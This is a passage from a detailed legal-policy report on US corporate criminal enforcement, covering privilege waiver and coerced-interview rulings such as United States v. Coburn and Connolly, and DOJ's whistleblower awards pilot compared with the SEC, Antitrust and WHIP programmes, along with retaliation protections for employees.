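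To reduce that risk, lawyers often give prosecutors spoken accounts of interviews, known as oral downloads, instead of handing over their notes. DLA Piper conducted 95 interviews about the bribery allegations and gave DOJ oral downloads of 45 of them, covering 18 people. After prosecutors charged Coburn and Schwartz, the two men demanded the underlying records, and Cognizant claimed privilege.

McNulty (2022), in *United States v. Coburn*, ruled largely against the company. By giving the information to DOJ while under threat of prosecution, Cognizant had destroyed its confidentiality. He found that it had waived privilege over three kinds of material:

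- all notes, memos and other records of any interview it had summarised for the government, aloud or in writing
- documents and communications whose contents the summaries had directly conveyed
- anything its lawyers had reviewed that formed any part of the basis for a presentation to DOJ

Cognizant then produced the interview memos but blacked out the passages it had not shared with DOJ. In April 2022 the judge ordered it to give the defendants complete versions of any memo that DOJ had heard part of, according to the company's own summary of the rulings (Cognizant 2024).

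The judge rejected the executives' argument that Cognizant had given up privilege over the whole investigation, and most of its private legal communications stayed protected. Other courts may disagree with his finding of a waiver, since a trial judge's ruling doesn't bind them. But the law firm Davis Polk cites a 2017 Florida decision that also found a waiver, in that case for 12 sets of interview notes and memos, after a company gave an oral download to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the regulator of US stock markets.

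Waiver partly offsets the company's advantage over the accused employee. Cognizant had given the government emails that might show Coburn or Schwartz trying to obstruct the internal investigation or end it early, so a magistrate judge ordered the company to produce emails that showed them helping the investigation. Waiver also makes cooperating riskier for the company, because people suing it may get the same material.

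### When the company's pressure counts as the government's

If a police department tells an officer to answer questions or lose their job, prosecutors can't use the answers against the officer in a criminal case. The Supreme Court set this rule in *Garrity v. New Jersey* (1967). It applies to private employers only if a court finds the employer's conduct fairly attributable to the government. Employees have tried to prove this in three important cases.

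The first, *United States v. Stein*, concerned legal fees. Under DOJ's 2003 policy, prosecutors could treat a company's payment of its employees' legal fees as a sign that it was protecting guilty employees. Gerger recalls that some prosecutors also penalised companies for sharing information with employees' lawyers under joint defence agreements, or for failing to fire people who refused to cooperate. The accounting firm KPMG had customarily paid for lawyers when its partners and employees were investigated over their work. After prosecutors investigating KPMG over tax shelters raised the fees with the firm, it capped its payments, made them conditional on cooperation and cut them off for anyone prosecutors charged.

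In August 2008 a federal appeals court held that the government was responsible for KPMG's decision and had violated the employees' right to counsel. It upheld the dismissal of charges against thirteen people. DOJ changed its policy the same day, and prosecutors may no longer hold a company's payment of employees' legal fees against it. Cognizant, for instance, told DOJ it would pay for a lawyer for the vice president who had implicated his superiors.

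*United States v. Connolly* (2019) dealt with the interviews. Deutsche Bank was under investigation over manipulation of LIBOR, a benchmark interest rate. According to Cleary Gottlieb, a federal regulator had asked the bank to "voluntarily" hire outside lawyers to review its trading and interview all relevant staff. The judge found that what followed was not voluntary. The government told the bank whom to interview and when, directed its lawyers on how to question the trader Gavin Black, and waited three and a half years before interviewing any employees itself. Law360's *What Gov't Outsourcing Ruling Means for Investigations* quotes the finding that Black had to sit for at least three interviews "upon pain of losing his job".

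The judge held that the government had outsourced its investigation and violated Black's right against self-incrimination. But the ruling gave Black no relief, because prosecutors had not used his statements at trial and the judge found no other taint in their investigation (Massey, Walker and colleagues, 2019, *U.S. v. Connolly*). An appeals court reversed his conviction in 2022 because the evidence did not prove a crime.

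Coburn and Schwartz relied on *Connolly* and lost. McNulty agreed that Cognizant had forced them to speak. But the August interviews took place before DOJ knew about the case, and he found no evidence that prosecutors had asked for Schwartz's second interview or suggested any questions. One prosecutor testified that he knew he must not direct the company's investigation. The government had also investigated extensively on its own, including issuing 25 grand jury subpoenas, interviewing 23 witnesses and obtaining video of Schwartz at a baseball game during the week he said he had been unwell.

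The executives argued more broadly that the Yates memo and the leniency pilot had themselves pushed Cognizant into the interviews. The judge accepted that the company had hoped to benefit from those policies and that its lawyers had partly shaped the investigation to fit them, but he held that a policy open to every company was not enough to make Cognizant an arm of the government. Cognizant also had its own reasons to investigate, such as possible shareholder lawsuits.

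This is a sensible line for a court to draw, since otherwise almost any company that cooperated would become a government agent. But it also lets prosecutors use a published incentive to achieve what they could not achieve with a direct order. They do not have to tell a company to question its employees under threat of dismissal if the company already knows it needs their names.

McNulty also refused to make prosecutors search Cognizant's files for evidence that might help the defence. Prosecutors must disclose favourable evidence they hold, but a cooperating company chooses much of what they receive. An employee who believes the files the company did not hand over would clear them has to seek those files by subpoena.

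### How the Cognizant case ended

DOJ declined to prosecute Cognizant on 13 February 2019, but its letter to the company's lawyers protected no individuals. In the letter, the U.S. Department of Justice (2019) acknowledged that members of senior management had taken part in the crime and directed it. It gave weight to Cognizant's disclosure, which came within two weeks of the board learning of the conduct and allowed DOJ to identify the individuals responsible. The company gave up about $19.4 million, the amount it had saved through bribery, and paid the SEC a $6 million penalty.

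A day later DOJ charged Coburn and Schwartz with twelve counts, alleging that they had authorised a contractor to pay a bribe of about $2 million. Both pleaded not guilty. Stanford's FCPA Clearinghouse records the later events in its *Enforcement Action Dataset* of foreign bribery cases. The trial was due to begin on 3 March 2025. On 10 February President Trump paused enforcement of the foreign bribery law by executive order. Prosecutors twice told the court that they still intended to go ahead, but on 4 March a new US Attorney for New Jersey asked for a 180-day delay to consider the order. His successor moved to dismiss the case on 1 April, and the court agreed two days later.

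In that motion, the U.S. Department of Justice (2025) cited its assessment of how the executive order applied to the case and wrote that further prosecution was "not in the interests of the United States at this time". It did not mention any weakness in the evidence. The dismissal was with prejudice, so DOJ cannot bring the charges again. In July 2025 the SEC and the two men jointly asked a court to end the SEC's civil case on the same terms, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC Dropping Bribery Case Against Former Cognizant Executives* (2025).

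Neither man's case reached a jury. Cognizant kept its leniency because the declination had depended on what the company gave prosecutors, not on whether they won. The two executives had lost their jobs and spent six years under indictment.

### How often prosecutors charge individuals

If the Yates memo worked as intended, prosecutors should have charged individuals in a larger share of corporate cases after 2015. Brandon Garrett, a law professor at Duke University, has compiled the longest series of figures. In *The Corporate Criminal as Scapegoat*, he examined 306 deferred and non-prosecution agreements from 2001 to 2014 and found that officers or employees had been charged at 104 of the companies, or 34%. Prosecutors had charged 414 people, most of them middle managers rather than senior executives. Sentences were usually light, and prosecutors lost many of the cases.

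The share was already lower just before the memo. The Nation reports that Garrett found individual charges in 20% of out-of-court settlements from 2012 to 2014 and 24% from 2016 to 2018. These two periods make the fairest comparison because Garrett seems to have counted both soon after they ended, when some charges may not yet have been brought. The rise of four percentage points is small enough to be chance. Garrett's *Declining Corporate Prosecutions* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2019) describes a "steady and low level" of individual charges and a continuing failure to make them a priority.

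Foreign bribery cases look slightly better for the memo. According to Mondaq's *DOJ's Yates Memorandum 5 Years Down the Road*, DOJ charged 69 people from 2010 to 2014 and 72 from 2015 to 2019. A single undercover operation produced 22 of the earlier charges, and without those the number rises from 47 to 72. Even so, only 26 of 119 corporate foreign bribery cases since 2006 had led to such charges against the company's employees.

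These counts can't isolate the memo's effect, because the mix of cases and DOJ's priorities change from year to year. The figures also stop before Monaco restored the Yates rule in 2021. Garrett's percentages cover only deferred and non-prosecution agreements, so they leave out companies that received declinations, such as Cognizant, which reported promptly and gave DOJ two senior executives to charge. Even so, the figures make a large effect seem unlikely. Companies may have supplied more names after 2015, but prosecutors did not charge people in many more of the cases they settled.

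Timing can distort the counts too. BizJet, an aircraft maintenance company in Oklahoma, reported that it had bribed officials in Latin America, and in March 2012 it accepted a deferred prosecution agreement and an $11.8 million penalty. DOJ had charged four former executives that January, but the charges stayed under seal until April 2013. Anyone counting in the intervening year would have recorded no prosecutions of BizJet employees.

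Two of the four pleaded guilty at once and cooperated. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Former Executives of Lufthansa Subsidiary Bizjet Charged with Foreign Bribery*, one faced a guideline range of 108 to 120 months in prison and the other 60 months, but each was rewarded with a sentence of probation with eight months of home detention. The former chief executive pleaded guilty in July 2014, after his arrest in Amsterdam.

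The fourth, sales manager Jald Jensen, remained abroad. Morrison Foerster's *Top 10 International Anti-Corruption Developments for October 2026* (2026) reports that Interpol and Panama's border service arrested him in May 2026, and that DOJ announced his guilty plea on 30 October. BizJet had settled more than fourteen years earlier, and its three-year agreement should have run out in 2015. Prosecutors had indicted Jensen before the company settled, so most of the delay was the time it took to find him.

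## What the government pays whistleblowers

Employees can also go to prosecutors themselves. The Criminal Division began a three-year whistleblower awards pilot on 1 August 2024. When an individual's information leads the government to take money or property from wrongdoers (forfeiture), the pilot pays that individual a share.

DOJ created the pilot under a law that lets the Attorney General pay awards for information leading to forfeiture. The department explained in its guidance for the pilot that other agencies already paid whistleblowers but their programmes left gaps (Department of Justice, 2024). One gap was fraud on private health insurers, which no federal programme covered before the pilot, according to *Whistleblowers Welcomed* (Quinn and Primelo, 2026).

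The division amended the guidance on 12 May 2025. Foley & Lardner's *DOJ Criminal Division Updates (Part 2)* (2025) finds that the amendments changed which crimes qualify but not the eligibility rules, the amounts or the three-year term.

### Who can claim

Only individuals can claim an award, not companies or other organisations. DOJ also excludes its own staff and other law enforcement staff, foreign officials, and anyone who lies to investigators or withholds important information from them.

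The most important exclusion is for people who "meaningfully participated" in the crime, which includes directing, planning or starting it, or knowingly profiting from it. DOJ can make an exception for someone whose role was so small that they were plainly among the least culpable of those involved. In the earlier bribery example, the salesperson who paid the bribe and the manager who approved it could not claim an award, but the assistant who booked the trip without knowing its purpose could. The finance clerk could also claim if they believed the consultancy fee was real. If they knew it was a bribe, DOJ would have to decide whether their role was small enough to qualify for the exception, and could still reduce the award if it was.

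A kickback or a special bonus counts as profiting from the crime, but ordinary pay does not. DOJ may also refuse an award to a manager who supervised the people or offices involved, even if the manager took no part in the crime.

In a fact sheet, the Department of Justice presented this rule as stricter than those of the SEC and two other agencies, which exclude only people who directed, planned or started the misconduct or were convicted of it. But Davis Polk saw even the exception for minor participants as a departure from DOJ's general practices, because it allows payments to people involved in a crime. The people who know most about a crime are often the ones who took part in it, so the strict rule probably deprives DOJ of some good evidence. If DOJ rejects a claimant because of their role, it considers whether they qualify for a non-prosecution agreement under a separate pilot for individuals,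 according to its answers to common questions.

The pilot also excludes anyone who could have claimed under another federal award programme by reporting the same scheme. For instance, an employee who reports foreign bribery by a company listed on a US stock exchange should generally claim from the SEC, while the pilot covers bribery by private companies. DOJ advises people who are unsure to submit their information to both programmes.

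### What counts as original information

A whistleblower must give DOJ original information in writing and declare under penalty of perjury that it is true. The information must be nonpublic, come from the person's own knowledge or analysis, and either be new to DOJ or add materially to what DOJ already has. The analysis can draw on public data if it reveals something the public does not generally know.

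DOJ does not treat information as original if the whistleblower:

- learned it through a communication protected by attorney-client privilege, or while representing a client
- took it entirely from news reports, court hearings or government reports, unless they were a source for them
- broke criminal law to get it, or knew that someone else had
- is a director or officer who heard the allegation from someone else or through the company's system for handling complaints
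- learned it through their job in compliance or internal audit, or while working for an outside firm that was investigating or auditing the company.

These exclusions matter in the internal investigations that companies conduct to earn leniency. An employee who first learns of a bribe when the company's lawyer asks about it in a privileged interview cannot claim an award for reporting it. A colleague who had already seen a false invoice for the bribe can still seek an award for reporting the invoice after being interviewed.

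Directors, officers, compliance staff, outside investigators and auditors can still claim if they reasonably believe that DOJ needs the information to prevent a crime likely to harm national security, lead to violence or cause certain kinds of imminent harm. They can also claim if they reasonably believe that the company is about to obstruct an investigation. Directors, officers and compliance staff can also claim once 120 days have passed since the company's senior legal or compliance officials, or their own supervisor, learned of the matter.

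The report must be voluntary, which generally means the whistleblower made it before the government asked them about the subject. One clause of the guidance defines a voluntary report as one made "in the absence of any government investigation", but another allows awards for information that significantly helps an investigation already under way. DOJ presumably does not apply the first clause literally, because the second would then cover almost nothing.

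Whistleblowers must then cooperate fully. They may have to hand over documents, give evidence at trial or work under the supervision of federal agents. They can stay anonymous to DOJ if a lawyer submits the information for them, but must identify themselves before DOJ will pay.

### Which crimes qualify

The pilot began with four subject areas: crimes by financial institutions, foreign corruption, bribery of US officials, and health care fraud. The health care category mainly covered fraud on private insurers, patients and investors. In May 2025 the Criminal Division widened it to federal health care offences generally, including fraud on public programmes, and added four more areas:

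- fraud on the United States in federal contracting or funding, outside health care
- trade, tariff and customs fraud
- immigration offences by companies
- corporate offences involving sanctions, support for terrorism, drug cartels or other international criminal organisations.

The Department of Justice's *Whistleblower Awards Pilot Program* page, updated on 6 October 2026, lists the same eight areas. None is specifically about AI, so an AI lab employee could claim an award only if they reported a crime in one of these areas.

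The new category for fraud on federal funding may be narrower than it looks, because the pilot does not pay people who could have claimed under another programme. One such programme is the False Claims Act, which lets private individuals sue on the government's behalf over false claims for federal money and keep part of what the government recovers.

A tip in a listed area also earns nothing unless prosecutors pursue the case. In 2025, for example, DOJ announced that it would no longer bring cases against cryptocurrency businesses for failing to register as money transmitters unless the failure was wilful. Foreign bribery enforcement stopped for months that year after President Trump's order, although Quinn and Primelo point to a $118 million settlement with a Guatemalan telecommunications company in November as evidence that it had resumed.

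### How large an award can be

DOJ pays nothing unless the information leads to a net forfeiture of more than $1 million. Net means what is left after DOJ has made transfers required by law and covered certain costs, including the cost of seizing the assets. Above the threshold, two percentages set the maximum:

maximum award = 30% of the first $100 million + 5% of the next $400 million

For a net forfeiture of $250 million, the first $100 million yields $30 million. The remaining $150 million adds 5%, or $7.5 million, for a total of $37.5 million. Any amount above $500 million adds nothing, so no award can exceed $50 million.

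| Net forfeiture | Maximum award | Share of the forfeiture |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million or less | Nothing | 0% |
| $10 million | $3 million | 30% |
| $100 million | $30 million | 30% |
| $250 million | $37.5 million | 15% |
| $500 million | $50 million | 10% |
| $2 billion | $50 million | 2.5% |

If several people qualify in the same case, the maximum applies to all their awards together. DOJ does not count a forfeiture toward the $1 million threshold if the whistleblower has to pay it or if it results from conduct in which they meaningfully participated.

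The formula sets only the maximum award, and the actual award can be far lower. DOJ considers how much the information mattered, how much the whistleblower helped and what hardship they suffered for reporting. The law firm Covington (2024) notes that an employee who reports inside the company first and helps with its investigation can receive more. DOJ can reduce an award for a minor role in the crime, for unreasonable delay, or for interfering with the company's compliance system.

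If DOJ decides that an award is appropriate and finds no reason to reduce it, it presumes that it will pay the full 30% of the first $10 million. A whistleblower with a clean record in a $50 million case can therefore hope for $3 million with some confidence, but the other $12 million of the possible $15 million award depends on DOJ's judgement.

The award formula counts forfeitures but not fines, so the same total penalty can produce very different awards depending on how prosecutors divide it. *Whistleblowers Welcomed* (Quinn 2026) cites the 2024 bribery case against Gunvor, a commodities trader, in which DOJ recovered $287 million in assets and $374 million in criminal penalties. The case was not part of the pilot. If it had been, and the whole $287 million had been net forfeiture, the maximum award would have been about $39.4 million, with nothing added for the $374 million in penalties.

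Whistleblowers may also go unpaid when their employers earn leniency. DOJ counts a forfeiture only when it has a final court order or an administrative declaration and the assets have reached its forfeiture fund. The profits a company gives up for a declination probably would not count. If they don't, an employee could give DOJ a good tip, see the company hand over millions, and get no award.

### Who gets paid before the whistleblower

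DOJ pays awards from the forfeited assets, and others have claims on the same money. The 2024 guidance sets this order:

1. DOJ makes the transfers required by law and covers the allowable costs.
2. Owners and lenders with a valid legal interest in the property receive their share, if the forfeiture case has not already dealt with it.
3. Individual victims who lost money receive compensation, as fully as the law allows.
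4. DOJ pays the whistleblower.
5. Companies and government agencies that were victims receive compensation.
6. DOJ shares what remains with other funds, foreign governments or other law enforcement agencies.

Suppose a fraud costs individual patients $15 million and leads to a net forfeiture of $20 million. The formula allows an award of up to $6 million, but only $5 million is left once DOJ has compensated the patients. If the patients had lost $20 million, the whistleblower would get nothing. If the victim were an insurance company, DOJ would pay the whistleblower before the insurer, and the award could be the full $6 million.

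This seems the right order, since it would be hard to justify paying an informant before a defrauded patient. But it makes the pilot less attractive to people who know about frauds on the public than to people who know about offences such as bribery and customs fraud, which may have no individual victims.

### DOJ's sole discretion

A whistleblower can meet every condition and still receive nothing. DOJ decides whether to pay and how much, and no one can appeal its decision or ask a court to review it. The guidance also contains a standard disclaimer that it creates no enforceable rights. However, DOJ undertakes to apply the policy that was in force when a whistleblower submitted their information, even if it later changes the programme.

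*The DOJ’s New Corporate Whistleblower Awards Pilot Program* (2024), by the whistleblower law firm Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, immediately attacked the discretionary, capped awards as items from the wish list of the US Chamber of Commerce and Wall Street. The criticism of the discretion is partly unfair, because DOJ says the law behind the pilot makes awards entirely discretionary. DOJ would probably have needed Congress to create a right to payment. But it gives no legal reason for the caps, so these look like its own choice.

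The uncertainty matters because whistleblowers may lose a job or a career years before any payment comes. A larger maximum payment does little to persuade someone who doubts that DOJ will pay at all.

### Tips and awards since 2024

The Department of Justice's corporate whistleblower pilot received more than 100 tips within about two months, according to Harasic-Yaksic, Moss and colleagues (2024) in *DOJ’s Corporate Whistleblower Pilot Program Hits the Ground Running*. The department's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Proposed eCollection eComments Requested; New Collection* (2026), a notice about a new online form, estimates that the pilot generally receives 30 to 60 tips a week and had received "well over 1,000" by 12 December 2025.

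Those figures are hard to reconcile. Even 30 tips a week would have produced more than 2,000 by that date, so either the pace rose over time or the total leaves out repeat submissions. Neither figure shows how many tips were useful or led to an investigation.

The pilot's record on awards is much thinner. DOJ's page for the pilot mentions no award, and in October 2026 it still described the claim forms as "available soon". Under the guidance, DOJ is supposed to publish every successful forfeiture from a corporate case in the listed areas, and whistleblowers then have 90 days to claim. In January 2026 Quinn found neither claim forms nor a list of cases. By then DOJ had settled corporate cases in those areas, and at least some of the settlements probably involved forfeiture. In one of the cases, Brink's, the armoured car company, agreed to pay more than $50 million over unlicensed money transmission.

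It is too early to conclude that DOJ does not intend to pay, because corporate investigations often take years and the forfeiture must be final before anyone can claim. But those delays do not explain why DOJ had published no claim form more than two years after the pilot began. Until it publishes one, a whistleblower with a successful case has no published way to ask for the money.

The pilot's three years run out at the end of July 2027. Under the guidance, DOJ will decide then whether to extend or change the pilot, and it announces no extension on its October 2026 page. In its notice about the online form, DOJ requested three years of authorisation, which would last well beyond the pilot's end. This may be routine, because three years is the longest period an agency can request. If the pilot ends, DOJ has committed to considering awards for information submitted while it was running.

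### How the SEC and the Antitrust Division pay

Three other programmes show how differently the government could have designed the pilot.

| Programme | What it covers | Minimum result | Award | When it pays | Is payment guaranteed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal Division pilot (2024) | Eight areas of corporate crime | Net forfeiture above $1 million | Up to 30% of the first $100 million and 5% of the next $400 million | After final forfeiture | No |
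| SEC (law of 2010) | Violations of securities law, including foreign bribery by listed companies | Penalties above $1 million | 10% to 30% of the money collected, with no dollar cap | After collection | Yes, if the whistleblower meets the conditions |
| Antitrust Division and Postal Service (2025) | Price-fixing, bid-rigging and related crimes that affect the Postal Service | Criminal fine or other recovery of at least $1 million | 15% to 30% | After recovery | No |
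| Fraud Whistleblower Incentive Program (2026) | Health care crimes and fraud on programmes run by eight federal agencies | Criminal charges | $10,000 to $30,000 | After charges | No |

Congress created the SEC's programme in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. A whistleblower who meets the conditions has a legal right to at least 10% of the money collected, and can challenge a refusal in a federal appeals court. The SEC sets the exact share, up to 30%. Fines count towards the total, so the maximum award for a settlement like Gunvor's would be 30% of the full $661 million, or about $198 million. That is roughly five times the pilot's maximum for the same case.

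The SEC also has a long record of paying whistleblowers. According to Quinn and Primelo, whistleblowers' information has led to more than $6.3 billion in penalties since 2011, and the SEC has paid more than $2.2 billion in awards. These totals cannot cover exactly the same cases, because the awards would then average about 35% of the penalties, which is above the legal limit. The awards total may be more recent, or it may include payments based on penalties that other agencies collected. Either way, a lawyer advising a client can point to the large sums the SEC has paid.

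The Antitrust Division started its programme with the Postal Service in July 2025. The division had no award fund of its own, but the Postal Service can legally pay rewards for information about offences that affect it. A whistleblower's chance of payment therefore depends partly on whether the crime affected the mail.

The programme made its first award, of $1 million, in January 2026, after EBLOCK, an online auction company for used vehicles, agreed to pay a $3.28 million penalty to settle criminal antitrust and fraud charges. The award was about 30% of the penalty, the top of the programme's range. Under the Criminal Division's pilot, the whistleblower would have received nothing, because a fine is not a forfeiture.

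The antitrust programme had existed for less than seven months by then. Few criminal cases go from a first tip to a settlement that quickly, so the investigation was probably under way before the programme began. The speed of the award is therefore weak evidence of how long a new whistleblower would wait. Its size is more useful evidence, because it shows the division was willing to pay at the top of its range when it had discretion to pay less.

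### The new programme for fraud tips

On 20 October 2026 DOJ's National Fraud Enforcement Division launched the Fraud Whistleblower Incentive Program (WHIP). It pays $10,000 to $30,000 for information that leads to criminal charges, even if there is no conviction or forfeiture. According to the Department of Justice's *Whistleblower Rewards Program* (2026) page, WHIP covers only health care crimes and fraud on programmes run by eight federal agencies, such as food assistance, student aid and small business loans. Its priorities are hospice, home health care, day care and special services fraud. As in the pilot, the information must be original and voluntary, and the whistleblower must not have actively taken part in the fraud.

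In *Justice Department Announces Innovative Whistleblower Rewards Program to Combat Fraud* (2026), the Department of Justice (DOJ) argues that whistleblowers should be more willing to report promptly if they can expect a known sum earlier. It points out that most government programmes pay only after a criminal case has fully ended, including any forfeiture and appeals. DOJ adds that whistleblowers remain eligible for larger awards from other programmes if their tips later lead to big penalties.

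That last assurance conflicts with the pilot's 2024 wording, which excludes people who could have claimed from any other government programme. Read literally, that wording would bar many health care whistleblowers from the pilot because WHIP now exists. DOJ clearly does not want that result, but whistleblowers would be safer if it wrote the assurance into the pilot's rules.

In *The Joker's Wild*, an essay for the former DOJ employees' network Justice Connection, Edward Baker (2026) accepts that the long wait for an award is a legitimate concern but argues that WHIP largely duplicates existing programmes. The pilot already covers federal health care offences, and the False Claims Act pays whistleblowers who report fraud on government programmes. Unlike the pilot, WHIP does not require a corporate crime or a forfeiture above $1 million, but Baker doubts that this difference matters much if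 DOJ is concentrating on the largest frauds, as he thinks it should.

His argument is stronger for large frauds than for small ones. A $400,000 fraud by a day care centre is too small for the pilot, and a lawyer may not think it worth a lawsuit under the False Claims Act. DOJ's priorities suggest that it wants tips about small operators as well as large ones, and WHIP fills a gap for tips about the small ones.

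Someone who knows about a large fraud could miss out on a much larger payment if they only submit a tip to WHIP. The False Claims Act generally pays whistleblowers 15% to 30% of what the government recovers, so a $5 million recovery would earn the whistleblower at least $750,000, or 25 times WHIP's highest payment. To claim that money, they would have to find a lawyer, file a lawsuit and wait, perhaps for years. WHIP requires only a tip, and some people may take the quick payment without learning that they could have claimed much more.

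Baker argues more broadly that WHIP will be less effective and less transparent than existing programmes and could further erode the rule of law. The launch lends some support to his point about transparency. Henderson (2026) reports in *WHIP Program* that the White House said tips must lead to a fraud conviction or a significant enforcement action, while President Trump described the payment as a 1% commission on the fraud uncovered. DOJ's published rules include neither that requirement nor the 1% rate. The SEC's programme is certainly clearer than this, but the pilot is a weaker example of transparency because DOJ has yet to publish a form for claiming an award under it.

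Paying before a trial also changes the incentives, because a whistleblower can keep the money even if a jury later acquits the person they accused. A defence lawyer can also tell the jury that the accuser has already been paid. Law360's *Whistleblower 'Gold Rush' Might Strain DOJ, Experts Warn* reports fears that the programme will attract many low-quality claims, which would burden businesses and take up prosecutors' time. DOJ pays nothing for a tip unless prosecutors think it good enough to charge someone, which gives it some protection, but prosecutors still have to read the bad tips.

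Henderson puts the programme's funding at $25 million from the Treasury. If all of it went on awards, it would pay for about 830 at the highest rate or 2,500 at the lowest. The pilot has no fixed budget, because each award comes out of the forfeiture that the whistleblower's information helped to produce.

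## Why employees report inside the company or outside it

An employee who discovers a crime at work can tell the company, the government, both or nobody. *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) has the most detailed figures on what employees lose and gain from that choice. It covers more than 5,000 lawsuits that whistleblowers filed from 1994 to 2012 under the False Claims Act, which rewards people for suing over fraud against the government.

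### What an employee has to weigh

Dey and colleagues estimated a whistleblower's expected reward at about $140,000 by multiplying an 18.5% chance of a settlement by an average settlement of $3.8 million and a whistleblower's share of 20%. Since most suits did not settle, the typical whistleblower probably received nothing. Those who received a reward waited an average of four years after filing.

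A whistleblower's odds of receiving an award can be poor even in a programme that must pay everyone who qualifies. According to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), the agency awarded more than $60 million to 48 people that year and turned down 275. Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Annual Report Confirms Decline in Whistleblower Award Payments* compares that total with $255 million the year before and $600 million in 2023. An employee considering DOJ's pilot has no published awards from which to judge the odds.

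Retaliation is a much more immediate prospect. Among the False Claims Act whistleblowers, 897 employees had reported internally before suing. Of these, 37% said the company had fired them, 16% said it had harassed them and 10% said it had threatened them. Only about 20% described no retaliation. These figures rely on the employees' own accounts. The rate among everyone who reports internally is probably lower, because people whose companies fixed the problem had little reason to sue.

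The researchers also compared whistleblowers with colleagues of the same sex and similar age who had held similar jobs at the same company. In the ten years after the lawsuit, the whistleblowers earned up to 8.6%, or $6,500, less per year. At that rate it would take more than 21 years to lose $140,000, and the researchers conclude that the reward seems to offset the cost.

That conclusion is probably too optimistic. The income figures are medians for whistleblowers' neighbourhoods, so they would not reflect a year without pay unless the person moved. Among 89 whistleblowers with online career profiles, rank-and-file employees went an average of 1.4 years between jobs. At the study's typical salary of $50,600, this gap alone would cost about $70,000, which the employee would have to cover long before any reward arrived.

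Many employees also feel loyal to the company and want it to fix the problem without being punished. Dey and colleagues cite a small 2010 study by Kesselheim and others in which nearly all the insiders had first tried to resolve matters internally. Few had intended to sue until they saw how their companies responded. Loyalty to colleagues makes the choice harder, because even if an employee reports internally to keep the matter private, the company may give those colleagues' names to DOJ in return for leniency.

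The employee must also judge whether the company will act. In the lawsuits, employees said that companies had ignored 60% of the allegations they raised internally, tried to cover up 10% and investigated only 6%. An earlier version of the study, Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2019), *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs*, found that employees were less likely to report internally at companies with weaker governance. Those companies were also less likely to investigate and more likely to retaliate, so employees seem to know fairly well which employers they can trust.

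### How the pilot encourages internal reports

DOJ says it designed the whistleblower awards pilot so that employees could report to the company first and still claim an award. Without special rules, employees who did so would risk losing the award. Suppose the finance clerk in the bribery example learns that the consultancy fee was a bribe and tells the compliance office on 1 March, and the company reports the bribe to DOJ on 1 May. If the clerk goes to DOJ on 15 June, prosecutors already have the information, and it may no longer count as original.

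Under the Department of Justice (DOJ) guidance, the clerk has 120 days from the internal report, until 29 June, to give DOJ the same information. If the clerk meets that deadline, DOJ treats the clerk's report as made on 1 March, ahead of the company's. The clerk can also get credit for evidence the company handed over, if it was the clerk's information or the results of an investigation which that information prompted.

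If DOJ contacts the clerk first, the clerk normally can't get an award. They can still claim one if they told the company before DOJ's request and answer DOJ within the 120-day deadline.

The protection is incomplete because, as the guidance is worded, the clerk keeps the earlier date only if the company later reports to DOJ. If the company stays silent, the clerk usually doesn't need the earlier date, since DOJ has heard nothing. But if a colleague who saw the same invoice went straight to DOJ in April, the clerk would have to show that their own information added something material.

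Compliance officers usually have to wait at least 120 days after alerting senior officials before they can claim an award, but only people who reach DOJ within 120 days get the earlier reporting date. Read literally, the two rules can both be satisfied on only one day. DOJ may not have intended this, but a compliance officer who waits the required time could find that the company has already told DOJ everything.

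An internal report can also raise the award. DOJ considers whether the employee reported internally before going to DOJ or at the same time, and whether they helped with the company's investigation. It also considers whether the company had adequate reporting channels, which should help employees who had no good way to report internally. DOJ does not say how much an internal report adds to the award. In cases with a net forfeiture of $10 million or less, it may add nothing, because DOJ already presumes it will pay the maximum award if no factors weigh against the whistleblower.

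Reporting to the company first can limit what other information an employee can use to claim an award. The law firm Foley & Lardner advises companies to have lawyers lead internal investigations, partly because employees cannot claim awards for what they learn in privileged conversations.

### What protects an employee from retaliation

The pilot gives employees little direct protection. DOJ asks whistleblowers to tell it about any retaliation, and it can respond by denying the company cooperation credit or taking enforcement action. It can also treat a company less favorably for using a confidentiality agreement to stop someone from talking to prosecutors about a crime the pilot covers. These are serious threats to a company seeking leniency, but they do not restore a dismissed employee's job or lost wages. Employees cannot sue under the pilot because it is a DOJ policy, not a statute.

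DOJ also promises to keep whistleblowers' identities confidential, with exceptions that include disclosures it must make to a defendant. Confidentiality protects employees less if they have already reported internally. If prosecutors ask about a payment that an employee has complained about, the company will probably guess who told them.

Congress has passed two main anti-retaliation laws for corporate whistleblowers. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects employees who report certain kinds of fraud, even if they tell only their own managers. It mainly covers companies with publicly traded securities, so an employee who reports bribery at a private company may have no claim under it. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 protects people who report violations of securities law. Its remedies are more generous, as the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Interprets Dodd-Frank Whistleblower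 Protections* (2018) explains.

| | DOJ pilot | Sarbanes-Oxley | Dodd-Frank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | DOJ policy | Statute | Statute |
| Does it protect someone who reports only internally? | No | Yes | No |
| What a dismissed employee can do | Tell DOJ, which may penalise the company | Complain to the Labor Department before going to court | Sue directly in federal court, with a longer time limit |
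| Back pay | None | Yes | Double, with interest |

Sarbanes-Oxley also made it a crime to retaliate against someone for giving law enforcement truthful information about a federal offence. That provision applies to private companies too, but prosecutors decide whether to use it.

The "No" in the Dodd-Frank column comes from *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers*. Paul Somers was a vice president at Digital Realty from 2010 to 2014. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Digital Realty Trust, Inc. v. Somers*, the company fired him after he reported possible securities violations to senior management. He sued under Dodd-Frank although he had not told the SEC, and two lower courts agreed that the law covered him.

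Somers's case depended on two passages in Dodd-Frank. One defines a whistleblower as someone who provides information about a securities violation "to the Commission", meaning the SEC. The other forbids employers from retaliating against a whistleblower for making disclosures that Sarbanes-Oxley protects. Since Sarbanes-Oxley protects internal reports, Somers argued that Dodd-Frank must protect them too.

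The Supreme Court ruled against him 9–0 on 21 February 2018, according to SCOTUSblog's *Digital Realty Trust, Inc. v. Somers*. The justices held that the definition settled the question. They reasoned that Congress had wanted people to tell the SEC, and that the second passage still had a use because it protected employees who reported to both the company and the SEC and suffered retaliation for the internal report.

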